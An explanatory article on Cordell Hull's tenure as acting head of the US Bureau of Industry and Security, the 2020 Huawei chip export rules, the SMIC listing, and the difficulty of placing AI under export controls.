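# Cordell Hull and US export controls on chips and AI

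## Who Cordell Hull is and how US export controls work

Cordell A. Hull ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of dual-use items, from November 2019 to December 2020. Dual-use items are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, including advanced computer chips. Under Hull, BIS stopped chipmakers abroad from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, with chips made using American software or equipment. The Biden administration later used the same kind of rule against Chinese supercomputing. Hull has since given public advice on how the United States should control chips and AI. He is not the Cordell Hull who was Franklin Roosevelt's Secretary of State from 1933 to 1944.

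### Career

Hull earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Minnesota and a law degree from the Catholic University of America, then worked on government investigations and litigation in private practice. He was at Squire Patton Boggs from 2005 to 2014, according to his LinkedIn profile, as cited in WTTL's *Industry Welcomes New Acting BIS Under Secretary* (2019), an article in a Washington trade newsletter.

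He then moved to the House of Representatives, where he was senior counsel to the Oversight Committee and general counsel to the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. According to *Cordell Hull*, a biography from the National Security Institute, a George Mason University centre where he later held a fellowship, he led the intelligence committee's legislative work on export controls and on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency group that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Congress passed a law on each subject in 2018. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives BIS its present powers, and the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) overhauled investment screening. Hull worked on both bills in Congress and then had to put them into effect at BIS.

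Hull moved to the Commerce Department in April 2019 as a deputy general counsel. He also covered the duties of the assistant secretary who deals with Congress. He took over BIS that November and left on 4 December 2020, telling Reuters (*US Commerce Official Key to China Policy to Resign*) that he would look for "the next challenge in the private sector".

By April 2023 Hull was a principal at WestExec Advisors, a Washington consultancy, as well as a global fellow at the Wilson Center and a visiting fellow at the National Security Institute, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Cordell A. Hull*. A biography at FPRI, a foreign-policy institute in Philadelphia, also lists work with the Atlantic Council's GeoTech Center and lectures at the University of Virginia. He then became head of trade and economic security policy at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's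 cloud-computing business, and taught as an adjunct professor at George Mason's Antonin Scalia Law School. He is now an executive vice president at Samsung and runs its public affairs in the United States and Canada. The Strauss Center's *Cordell Hull* also lists him as a senior fellow.

The biographies don't date Hull's last two moves, but he probably changed employers around March 2025, judging by two items from that month, neither of which names him. Reuters' *Samsung seeking US public affairs head with Trump ties, newspaper says* (2025) relayed a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung wanted a successor to Mark Lippert, its head of North American public affairs. Six days later, Amazon's *Head, Trade & Economic Security Public Policy, AWS Public Policy, Americas* (2025) advertised a job with almost exactly Hull's title.

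He practiced law for years before entering government, and all of his later jobs are in consulting, corporate policy or teaching. Both companies also have business that export rules can hurt. *Samsung leadership shake-up names new memory and mobile chiefs* (Popa, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Samsung had paused shipments to China under new US rules.

Hull gave the fullest statement of his views on 13 April 2023, during his WestExec period, when he testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The hearing was about China's pursuit of defence technologies. Hull was appearing before the commission for the first time, and he shared a panel on policy tools with Martijn Rasser and Emily Kilcrease. Hull (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, said that he was speaking as a visiting fellow of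 the National Security Institute and that the views were his own, not those of any organisation he belonged to.

### An acting head

The Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security heads BIS. The president appoints the under secretary with the Senate's consent, but nobody confirmed by the Senate had held the post since 2018. In January 2019 a deputy was "performing the non-exclusive functions and duties" of the job, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Leadership* page. Nazak Nikakhtar, whom the Senate had already confirmed as an assistant secretary, took over those duties in February, and President Trump nominated her for the permanent post in April.

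On 29 August 2019 Nikakhtar gave up the acting duties and returned to her other job, but she did not withdraw from the confirmation process. Neither she nor the department gave a reason, though *Nominee to head U.S. export controls bureau gives up acting duties* (Reuters, 2019) describes some of the circumstances. Two senators had refused to advance the nomination until they saw a report, to which she had contributed, that classed car imports as a threat to national security. One unnamed source thought that divisions inside the bureau had hampered her, and described her as a China hawk often at odds with industry. Another said she was very willing to meet companies. When she stepped down, BIS had not answered more than 130 applications to sell American goods to Huawei.

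WTTL compared the under secretary's post to a seat in a game of musical chairs. The gun makers' trade association welcomed the change and mentioned Hull by name. Nikakhtar had reportedly tried to stop or slow new rules that moved control of many firearms exports from the State Department to Commerce.

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 governs such arrangements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the "first assistant" to a vacant office takes over by default, but the president may instead choose a senior official of the same agency or anyone the Senate has confirmed to another post. The acting official may serve for a limited period from the date of the vacancy, and also while a nomination to the office is before the Senate, even if the nominee is someone else.

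Courts have usually held that an acting officer has the same authority as the officer he replaces, so Hull could do whatever a confirmed under secretary could do. But he lacked tenure and the standing that comes with a Senate vote. There was also a legal risk. If an official is serving in breach of the statute, any act he performs that is reserved for the office-holder has no force, and anyone it injures can sue. An official's exact title therefore matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security leadership page from December 2020 lists Hull as "Acting" under secretary and an official below him as "performing the non-exclusive functions and duties" of an assistant secretary. Agencies use the second phrase when they give the delegable parts of a job to someone who does not formally hold it, even temporarily.

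### What the head of BIS can decide

Hull oversaw export policy, licensing and enforcement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Cordell A. Hull*. BIS can make some decisions in these areas on its own. If its staff cannot verify that a foreign company is what it claims to be, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, and exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for sales to it. BIS can also change how it punishes violations. In June 2022, after Hull's time, it sent its enforcement staff a memorandum telling them to stop agreeing to settlements that let companies neither admit nor deny wrongdoing.

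The Entity List is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of parties that may not receive items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) without a licence. BIS writes and enforces the EAR, but an End-User Review Committee decides who is on the list. Commerce chairs the committee, State, Defense and Energy have seats, and Treasury joins where appropriate. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or modify an entry. So the other members can outvote Commerce on adding a company, and any one member can block its removal.

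In practice, Commerce, which chairs the committee and issues the rules, seems to have more power than its one vote suggests. On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured adding Megaspeed, a Singapore company through which Chinese firms have obtained Nvidia chips, to an export control list. He blamed the delay on Commerce, which he said "has the pen", according to AP's *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). AP does not name the list, but if Bessent meant the Entity List, Treasury, State and Defense would have three of the five votes, enough to add Megaspeed, and Commerce could still hold up the listing.

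### One shipment through the rules

Suppose a German company builds a laboratory instrument with some American chips in it and sells it to a buyer in China for $100,000. Does the company need permission from the US government?

The company first has to determine whether the instrument is "subject to the EAR." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets out the criteria. Everything physically in the United States is subject to the EAR, and so is everything of US origin, wherever it is. A German instrument meets neither condition, but a foreign-made product also comes under the EAR if controlled US parts or software make up more than a certain share of its value. This share, called the de minimis threshold, is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and Cuba.

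If the controlled American chips in the instrument are worth $20,000, they make up 20 percent of its value. The instrument is then subject to the EAR if sold to Iran, but not if sold to China. With $30,000 of chips, it is subject to the EAR in both cases. The exporter has to calculate this percentage, counting only controlled US content. Some goods have no threshold, so any amount of the specified US content makes them subject to the EAR. These include certain military items bound for China and some chipmaking machines.

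A product with no American parts can still come under the EAR if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment to produce it. This is the foreign direct product rule, which Hull's bureau, BIS, rewrote for Huawei.

Suppose the instrument contains $30,000 of controlled chips and is therefore subject to the EAR. The company must next classify it, because not everything subject to the EAR needs a licence. The Commerce Control List sorts sensitive items by technical description and gives each class a code; 3A001, for instance, covers certain semiconductors. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, which covers most ordinary goods. Military equipment comes under separate State Department rules. Companies that cannot tell which rules apply can ask for a ruling. BIS worked on 226 such requests in the 2021 fiscal year, and Hull says they often take several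 months.

Whether an item needs a licence depends on both its code and its destination, because BIS restricts different items for different countries. An instrument that could go to Japan without a licence might need one for China. An EAR99 item usually needs no licence for either country.

Whether an export needs a licence may depend on the buyer. The Federal Register (2008) describes the Entity List as public notice of parties whose presence as a recipient can trigger a licence requirement, which for many of them extends to EAR99 goods. When BIS started the list in 1997, it held mostly front companies and people involved in weapons proliferation. By Hull's count in April 2023, it had 631 parties based in China, some of them very large companies. A party can be listed if it has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or if it poses a significant risk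 of becoming involved. In Hull's experience, the government almost always waited until the conduct had occurred before listing a party.

Hull also pointed to a practical weakness in how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed subsidiaries. It listed each one separately, with its address, and it is not hard for a company to change its name or move. The rule text that BIS displayed in July 2026 does cover ownership. It lets a foreign company that is at least half owned by listed entities ask the committee to exclude it from its owner's entry.

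A sale to an unlisted buyer can also require a licence, depending on what the buyer does and how it plans to use the instrument. Since 2007 BIS had required licences for certain items meant for military use in China. In April 2020, under Hull, it extended the requirement to military users there, regardless of how they planned to use the item, and widened the range of goods. BIS later published a list of such users but warned that it was incomplete, so our German company would still have to look into its customer. It could not avoid the rule by choosing not to look, because "knowledge" under the EAR covers both awareness that something is highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts.

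If the classification, the country or the buyer triggers a licence requirement, the company checks whether a licence exception covers the sale, such as the one for replacement parts for equipment already exported. If none fits, the company applies to BIS for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on the policy under which officials review the application. Under a case-by-case policy, they weigh the particular sale. Under a presumption of denial, they start from refusal, and the applicant has to give them a reason to decide otherwise. The April 2020 rule on military users set a presumption of denial. Each entry on the Entity List has its own review policy, given in a column of the list, as a later notice in the Federal Register explains, so two listed companies can face very different odds of getting the same instrument.

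BIS often does little checking after it grants a licence. In the 2021 fiscal year it processed 41,446 licences and completed 1,030 end-use checks, or about one for every forty licences. In these checks, officials try to confirm that an item is where it should be and is being used as the buyer said it would be. Checks in China also need the Chinese government's approval in advance, and Hull told the Commission that the process involved long delays. A company that breaks the rules risks a civil fine of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, and BIS can take away its right to export from the United States.

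## How the 2020 rules cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips

Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, six months before Hull took over BIS. But the listing covered only items subject to the EAR, which left out many of the chips Huawei wanted. A chip made in Taiwan or Malaysia with little controlled American content was not subject to the EAR, even if an American company sold it.

*In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two ways Huawei kept getting chips. Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx kept selling it chips made outside the United States. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon also designed replacements for American chips, using American software. Foundries abroad (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) produced these replacements, largely on American machines. Industry sources told CSIS that American firms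 were losing more of Huawei's business to the replacements than to the ban itself. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complained in May 2020 that Huawei was undermining the restrictions by designing its own chips, but added that this effort was "still dependent on U.S. technologies".

BIS already had a foreign direct product rule, but it was too narrow to exploit that dependence. The rule covered foreign-made items only if they were themselves sensitive, for instance because BIS controlled them for national security reasons, so it usually didn't cover ordinary phone chips.

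### The rule of 15 May 2020

The new rule took effect on 15 May, and the Federal Register (2020) published it four days later. BIS added a new label, "footnote 1", to the Entity List entries for Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates outside the United States. A foreign-made item needed a licence if it met the conditions in either of two paragraphs and the exporter knew it was destined for a company with this label.

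Paragraph (a) dealt mainly with designs. It covered anything Huawei produced or developed, if it was the direct product of software or technology that was subject to the EAR and fell into any of sixteen classes. These classes span electronics, computing and telecommunications, and include chip-design software. So if HiSilicon's engineers designed a chip with American software, their design became subject to the EAR.

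Paragraph (b) dealt with factories, and a chip had to meet two conditions to fall under it:

- The foreign plant that made the chip, or a "major component" of that plant, was the direct product of US-origin technology or software in the same sixteen classes.
- The chip was the direct product of Huawei's software or technology, which in practice meant that Huawei had designed it.

A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a foundry couldn't avoid the rule by replacing most of its American machines. This paragraph of the rule applied whether or not Huawei's design was itself subject to the EAR.

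BIS reviewed licence applications under a presumption of denial. Until 14 September, however, foundries could ship chips to Huawei without a licence if they had started producing them before 15 May.

Industry had asked to comment before any such rule took effect, but BIS took comments only afterwards, which ECRA permits. Even so, trade groups were relieved. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Increases Restrictions on Huawei, Issues Direct Product Rule Changes*, a senior Commerce official told reporters that the government had kept the rule narrow to spare chip companies and toolmakers. The head of the Semiconductor Industry Association said it looked less damaging than the "very broad approaches previously considered".

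### The rule of 17 August 2020

The rule stopped Huawei from having its own designs made abroad, but Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed, even if they were made on the same production line. Some comments BIS received described ways for Huawei to keep buying. BIS also acknowledged that the rule was unfair to sellers whose comparable products were already subject to the EAR.

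Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) set out the fix. BIS struck the requirement that Huawei had produced or developed the item from paragraph (a), and the matching condition about Huawei's design from paragraph (b). The sixteen classes stayed the same. What now counted was Huawei's place in the transaction. An exporter needed a licence if it knew either of these things:

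- The item would go into, or help to make or develop, any part, component or equipment that Huawei produced, purchased or ordered.
- Huawei was a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser, consignee or end-user.

The August 2020 change extended the restrictions to off-the-shelf chips. After that, suppliers no longer had to determine whether a chip design counted as Huawei's. They had told BIS that they couldn't always tell, because several companies often contribute to one chip. BIS also said that unfinished wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, counted as items under the rule.

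One association asked BIS to exempt older kinds of chip, such as radio components made with 28-nanometre or coarser processes. BIS refused, saying the government needed to review every transaction. But it softened its policy for items that could support only equipment below the 5G level, agreeing to consider those applications case by case. Applications for everything else still faced a presumption of denial.

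The same notice added 38 affiliates to the Entity List, bringing the number of listed Huawei companies to 153. Twenty-two of the 38 were cloud-computing businesses. According to BIS, Huawei would probably have used unlisted affiliates to get around the restrictions.

BIS also ended the temporary general licence, a standing permission it had issued soon after the 2019 listing and repeatedly extended. Companies had relied on it to keep existing Huawei networks running and to support phones that customers already owned. They warned of high costs, particularly in rural America, where as many as a quarter of carriers had Huawei equipment, according to one trade group. BIS kept only the part that lets companies tell Huawei about security flaws in its products.

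### Two chips on three dates

Suppose HiSilicon uses American software to design a processor for a 5G phone, and a Taiwanese foundry makes it. The foundry also makes a standard 5G chip for a Taiwanese chip designer, which sells it to Huawei. The foundry uses the same American machines for both chips, and neither chip contains enough controlled American parts to make it subject to the EAR.

| Production starts and chip ships | Chip that Huawei designed | Standard chip from another designer |
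|---|---|---|
| Before 15 May 2020 | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Between 15 May and 16 August | Licence needed, presumption of denial | No licence needed |
| From 17 August | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

Under the May 2020 rule, the Huawei chip falls under paragraph (b) because Huawei designed it and the foundry uses American machines. The standard chip is made on the same machines but needs no licence, because Huawei didn't design it. Under the August rule, the standard chip needs a licence because Huawei is the purchaser, regardless of who designed it. Sending the chip to a contract manufacturer instead would still require a licence if the manufacturer was going to put it into phones that Huawei had ordered.

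BIS set the same 14 September deadline for both grace periods. If the foundry began a batch of Huawei's processors on 10 May, or a batch of the standard chips on 10 August, it could still ship them in early September. After August, a 4G version of either chip would have had a better chance of approval, because officials would have reviewed the application case by case.

### Hull's part

Hull headed the bureau that issued both rules, and Reuters credited him with helping to craft policy on exports to China. But Ross signed the May rule, and Matthew Borman, a deputy assistant secretary, signed the August one. The interagency End-User Review Committee chose the 38 affiliates. A State Department official joined Commerce's call with reporters to explain the May rule.

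Hull has described his role modestly. In May 2022 he told a symposium that he'd had a "front-row seat" for the Huawei controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US, China Not in a 'Cold War,' but 'Trend Lines' Worsening*. In his 2023 testimony he wrote that "the U.S. government" had decided more action was needed. As acting head he was answerable for the bureau's actions, but none of these accounts links a particular clause to him, so calling him the author of the rules would go too far.

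### The SMIC listing

Hull had even less to do with the later formal decision to list Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry and so the obvious one for Huawei to turn to after losing its foreign foundries. The listing took effect on 18 December 2020. Export Compliance Daily's *Head of BIS to Leave Next Month* (2020) had given Hull's last day as two weeks before that, though he may have taken part in earlier discussions about SMIC.

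The Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020, citing its ties to the Chinese military industry (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2020). Suppliers now needed a licence to send SMIC and ten related companies anything subject to the EAR. Officials would apply a presumption of denial to items "uniquely required" to produce chips at 10 nanometres and below (smaller numbers label more advanced generations of manufacturing technology) and consider all other items case by case.

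The word "uniquely" greatly weakened the presumption. A machine that etches 7-nanometre chips can usually also etch 14-nanometre chips, so it isn't uniquely required for the advanced ones. Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio made this objection in a letter to Ross three days after the listing took effect, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) published. Citing public remarks by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, they wrote that SMIC could reuse nearly 95 percent of the tools it needed for chips below 10 nanometres from older generations. They wanted BIS to replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing" and raise the threshold to 16 nanometres. They also asked for a foreign direct product rule covering chipmaking equipment for SMIC, and were puzzled that Commerce hadn't applied what it had just learned from Huawei. Ross had called the listing a "necessary measure",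 according to *Two lawmakers urge US to further tighten restrictions on China's SMIC*.

The critics were largely right about the wording. Industry sources told CSIS that the reuse rate between these generations was sometimes above 90 percent. Suppliers truthfully said so in their licence applications, which Commerce often approved. Some equipment didn't need a licence at all, because American firms had made it in Singapore or Malaysia. Huawei had used much the same gap in 2019. The clearest example of a uniquely required item was the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest chip patterns. But only ASML of the Netherlands makes complete machines, so keeping them out of China depended on the Dutch government.

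From November 2020 to April 2021, the US government approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, according to a Reuters analysis that CSIS quotes. That figure is what suppliers had permission to ship, so actual sales may have been much smaller. In a later letter, McCaul (2024) put the refusal rate over a six-month period at under 1 percent. Reviewers then became stricter, and after August 2021 they typically refused applications for SMIC's most advanced plants. But SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022. McCaul and a colleague were still attacking the "loophole-riddled licensing policy" in a letter that Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported.

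In 2023, Hull cited the SMIC listing to argue that fixed thresholds date quickly. The 10-nanometre threshold was two generations behind the leading edge when BIS set it, and the industry moves to a new generation about every two years. That is true, but it doesn't explain SMIC's early progress, because most of the tools SMIC needed were open to case-by-case approval from the start.

### Did the Huawei rules work?

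In his testimony, Hull called the foreign direct product rule a "sea change" and wrote that its use against Huawei "paid almost immediate dividends". His example is Britain, which had earlier decided to allow Huawei into its telecommunications networks. On 14 July 2020 the British government announced that it would remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027, and it gave the American rule as one reason. This was about a month before the August rule, so the narrower May version was enough to help change an ally's policy.

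The commercial damage was severe but took longer to appear. Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. It sold its Honor phone brand and part of its server business, which let it save its remaining chips for network equipment and its best phones. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million that year. Some supply did continue under licence. In the same six months as the SMIC approvals, the government approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers, worth $61 billion. CSIS describes the chips that still qualified for licences as less advanced.

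Huawei's stockpile explains much of the delay. Huawei had reportedly been hoarding chips before the May rule, and by Hull's account it ran out only at the end of 2022, more than three and a half years after it went on the Entity List. The report he cited for that date was about advanced phone chips that Huawei had designed itself, so other stocks may have lasted longer. Hull used the stockpile as an example when responding to a common request from industry for advance notice of new controls, which would help companies plan. He sympathized but thought notice would only make stockpiling worse.

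His argument is sound but incomplete, because Huawei had plenty of warning anyway. The government had been openly considering a rule for months before May 2020. The May rule then gave foundries 120 days to finish and ship chips already in production, and it did not cover standard chips, which were restricted only by a second rule three months later, in August. CSIS blames the gap between the two rules for a "massive stockpiling effort". If BIS had issued the August version in May, with a shorter grace period, Huawei would probably have had a smaller reserve. But that would also have been harder on foundries and their other customers, and BIS had worked with producers to set the length of the grace period.

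In August 2023, four months after Hull testified, Huawei released the Mate60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometre processor designed by HiSilicon and made by SMIC. The phone doesn't disprove Hull's claim, which was only that the rule made it "more difficult" for adversaries to obtain American technology. Huawei had sold 7-nanometre phones in 2018, and its competitors had moved on by the time it returned to that generation about five years later. But the phone does show a weakness in the rule. On its face, the August 2020 rule applied to SMIC as well as TSMC, since both depended on American machines. TSMC had stopped making Huawei's chips, but SMIC was a Chinese company with state backing and had far less reason to comply. CSIS thought the circumstances suspicious enough for an immediate inquiry, though it didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

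The controls also gave China a stronger reason to build its own industry. Hull told the symposium in 2022 that Beijing was trying to wean itself off Western technology "in large part because of export controls and sanctions". Chinese spending on chip self-sufficiency began well before the Huawei rules, so the rules can't be the only cause.

Huawei's Ascend AI chips are now a more important test than its phones. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who held Hull's old post, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 of them that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). That figure now looks far too low. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that Huawei had produced 800,000, against 4.5 million AI chips sold by Nvidia, the American market leader.

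Epoch AI expects output of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* carried a Bloomberg report of plans for up to 1.6 million dies. The two figures are roughly in line, although a die is a single piece of silicon and some Ascend chips contain two. Adjusted for performance, the 2026 output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei is doing much better at home. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers. Huawei's difficulty is making enough chips, and in September 2026 it admitted that supply couldn't keep up, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

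The 2020 rules only partly explain that shortage, because later controls on chipmaking equipment also hold Huawei back. The rules also didn't keep foreign chips out entirely. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI says Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of such parts in 2024 and 2025. Epoch expects the reserve to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

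## Why AI is hard to put under export control

The Huawei rules dealt with chips, which BIS could define by the software and machines that produced them. Congress had also told the government to control important new technologies, and in 2018 BIS named AI as a candidate. BIS made much less progress on AI than on chips. In Hull's year it controlled one narrow type of AI software, and in 2023 Hull told the US-China Commission that he still struggled to say what a control on AI should cover.

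### What section 1758 requires

Section 1758 of ECRA deals with "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that the government doesn't already control strictly. Congress gave criteria but no precise definition of "emerging", as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2020) pointed out. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify a technology. They draw on public and classified information, on CFIUS cases and on expert committees. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether a control would hold back American work on it, and whether a control would actually limit its spread.
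2. The public gets a chance to comment during this process.
3. Commerce imposes a control. It can choose how strict to be, but it must at least require a licence for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, which covers China. It can publish a rule or, as an interim measure, inform a particular company that it needs a licence.
4. The State Department proposes the control to an international regime, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use items. If the regime hasn't adopted it after three years, US officials may decide whether to keep the control alone.

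The resulting list also affects investment. A technology identified under section 1758 becomes a "critical technology" for CFIUS, and foreigners who invest in an American business that produces, tests or develops it may have to notify the committee, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains. A foreign fund buying a stake in a start-up with a promising military use for AI may have no duty to tell the government if BIS hasn't yet listed the technology.

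Hull thought this link was well-intentioned but too slow, partly because the government prefers to agree controls with other countries. He suggested that Congress separate the two systems by naming sensitive sectors and requiring any foreign buyer in them, wherever it was based, to file a short declaration with CFIUS. He preferred this to a list of adversary countries, though he found such a list tempting, because, he wrote, Chinese companies increasingly use corporate structures that hide who they are. Someone would still have to decide which companies belong to the AI sector, which is hard when so much software uses AI. But a mistake would do less harm, because an unnecessary declaration is a smaller burden than an unnecessary export licence.

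### What BIS controlled in Hull's year

BIS had started the section 1758 process in November 2018 with a notice asking for comments on broad categories of technology, including AI and machine learning. Its first control on AI software came on 6 January 2020, about seven weeks after Hull took over. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model used to recognise images. The network's job must be to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, and point clouds, which are sets of data points that map a surface. The software must also do all of the following:

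- It gives the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples.
- It adjusts the positive examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation.
- It trains the network to detect the object from the examples.
- It uses the trained network to find the object in other imagery, by matching rotational patterns.

An analyst could use such a program to mark trucks in a few satellite photographs and then search thousands more for trucks. Exporters needed a licence to send it anywhere except Canada, and officials reviewed applications case by case.

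BIS imposed this control through 0Y521, a holding category it had created in 2012, rather than through the section 1758 process. The category lets BIS control an item at once and work out a permanent classification later. The control lasts a year unless BIS renews it, and BIS extended this one to January 2022, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021). Leiter, in *Commerce Department Will Move Forward With More Stringent Export Controls*, thought the result was largely the same as under section 1758, and the software did become a critical technology for CFIUS.

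BIS formally identified its first emerging technologies in June 2020, and none of them related to AI. DLA Piper's *First emerging technologies identified and controlled for export in the EAR* (2020) lists 24 precursor chemicals for chemical weapons, the coronavirus related to Middle East respiratory syndrome, and rigid-walled, single-use chambers for growing biological material. The Australia Group, a regime for chemical and biological items, had agreed on them that February.

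In October BIS added to its control list six technologies that Wassenaar members had agreed to control in 2019. Two were for advanced chipmaking: software for designing extreme ultraviolet lithography masks, and technology for finishing wafers for 5-nanometre chips. The others were machine tools that combine 3D printing with computer-controlled cutting, tools for breaking into phones and computers to extract data, software for monitoring communications obtained from telecoms operators, and suborbital craft.

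Work on controlling foundational technologies was even less advanced. On 27 August 2020, two years after Congress passed the law, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies*. The Bureau suggested chipmaking equipment, lasers, sensors and underwater systems as candidates. It also asked the public how to define "foundational", and whether to control end uses and end users instead of, or as well as, the technologies themselves.

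### Complaints about the delay

Senators from both parties were already impatient when Hull arrived. On 18 November 2019, Chuck Schumer and Tom Cotton wrote to Commerce Secretary Ross that the department had been "slow", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce 'Slow' to Propose Controls on Emerging Tech* (2019). They said it had fallen behind Treasury, which had already proposed rules under the new investment law. In April 2020, Marco Rubio said that "a lot more needs to be done", according to Communications Daily's *Do More to Restrict Emerging Tech Exports to China* (2020). By the time Hull resigned, industry and outside experts were making the same criticism, Export Compliance Daily reported.

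The harshest criticism came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), before which Hull later testified. In June 2021 it complained that nobody could tell how, whether or when BIS would use the expert advice it had asked for, and concluded that Commerce had "failed" to carry out its responsibilities.

Ross came closest to giving an official reply during Hull's year, when the Department of Commerce announced in October 2020 that it had controlled 37 emerging technologies. That figure probably counts many of the June chemicals individually, since Cleary Gottlieb's account of the year's controls covers only ten technologies. Hull did not directly answer the critics in his leaving statement, but said he was proud of what BIS had achieved on national security.

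His successor, Jeremy Pelter, answered the commission in September 2021. He took the criticism "to heart" but wouldn't stop trying to agree controls with other countries just to publish them faster, Export Compliance Daily reported. This is a reasonable defence of the June and October additions, because a buyer refused by an American supplier can't turn to a supplier in another member country if that country has adopted the same control.

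But it doesn't explain the lack of broader AI controls, because BIS first had to decide what to propose to the other countries. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, suspected that the task itself was the problem. He argued in *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies* that Congress might have ordered something close to a "null set", a category with nothing in it.

### Hull's four reasons

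Hull's explanation was less sweeping. He thought the government was generally good at identifying technologies of concern, with help from its own researchers, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. He considered AI and quantum computing exceptions and gave four reasons.

People disagree about the state of the art in AI, and so about what is worth controlling. Many of the comments on the 2018 notice disputed that AI and quantum computing were emerging technologies. This was a weak legal objection, since section 1758 also covers foundational technologies. The practical problem was more serious, because BIS needed someone to tell it which kinds of AI were advanced enough to matter. Thea Kendler, who later ran export administration at BIS, told an advisory committee in 2022 that she was "really having trouble" finding anyone to name specific technologies, according to Export Compliance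 Daily's *BIS Having Trouble Identifying Specific Emerging Tech, Official Says* (2022). She asked the committee's members to tell her who could name some if they couldn't.

Hull's second difficulty is scoping, or deciding what a control should cover. His example was the voice assistant on a phone. Few people would want BIS to spend its limited time licensing that, but they might feel differently if the same or similar technology let soldiers launch munitions by voice command. Both products recognise speech and turn it into an instruction, so a control based on the technical features of speech recognition could easily cover both or neither.

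Under Section 1758, Commerce needn't require a licence for a finished product that an American company generally sells to its customers. That could exempt the phone, but it doesn't help BIS describe the weapon's software. Another option is to describe one kind of product in great detail, as the geospatial control does. But a developer could put a program outside that control's definition by removing only the graphical interface.

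Hull also warned about foreign availability. The United States leads in several AI and quantum technologies but has no monopoly, and experts told him that controls would be self-defeating in the many segments where it isn't ahead. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at Commerce, lists night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption among the cases where strict American controls encouraged foreign alternatives. Agreement among suppliers helps when they are the only source, as with some chipmaking tools, but it does little about AI that Chinese companies have already developed.

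BIS also has to decide when to act. If it acts while a technology is still in research, it may hold back American scientists. If it waits until companies have adopted the technology and the military uses are clear, rivals may already have it. Definitions can also become outdated. The geospatial rule applies only to software that trains convolutional networks, but developers have since started using transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to analyse images as well. Software that trained only a transformer to find the same trucks would not meet the definition.

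The last two problems are hard to solve together. The best remedy for foreign availability is to persuade other suppliers to adopt the same control, but Hull told the commission that getting a technology through an international regime can take several years.

### Controlling the user instead of the technology

Hull wrote that the "easiest" approach, "though I am not sure the most effective", would be to control end uses and end users, and to add licence requirements for exports above certain technical thresholds to particular destinations. Officials reviewing applications would consider what buyers could get elsewhere, but would still look at any American item that might help China's military or intelligence services.

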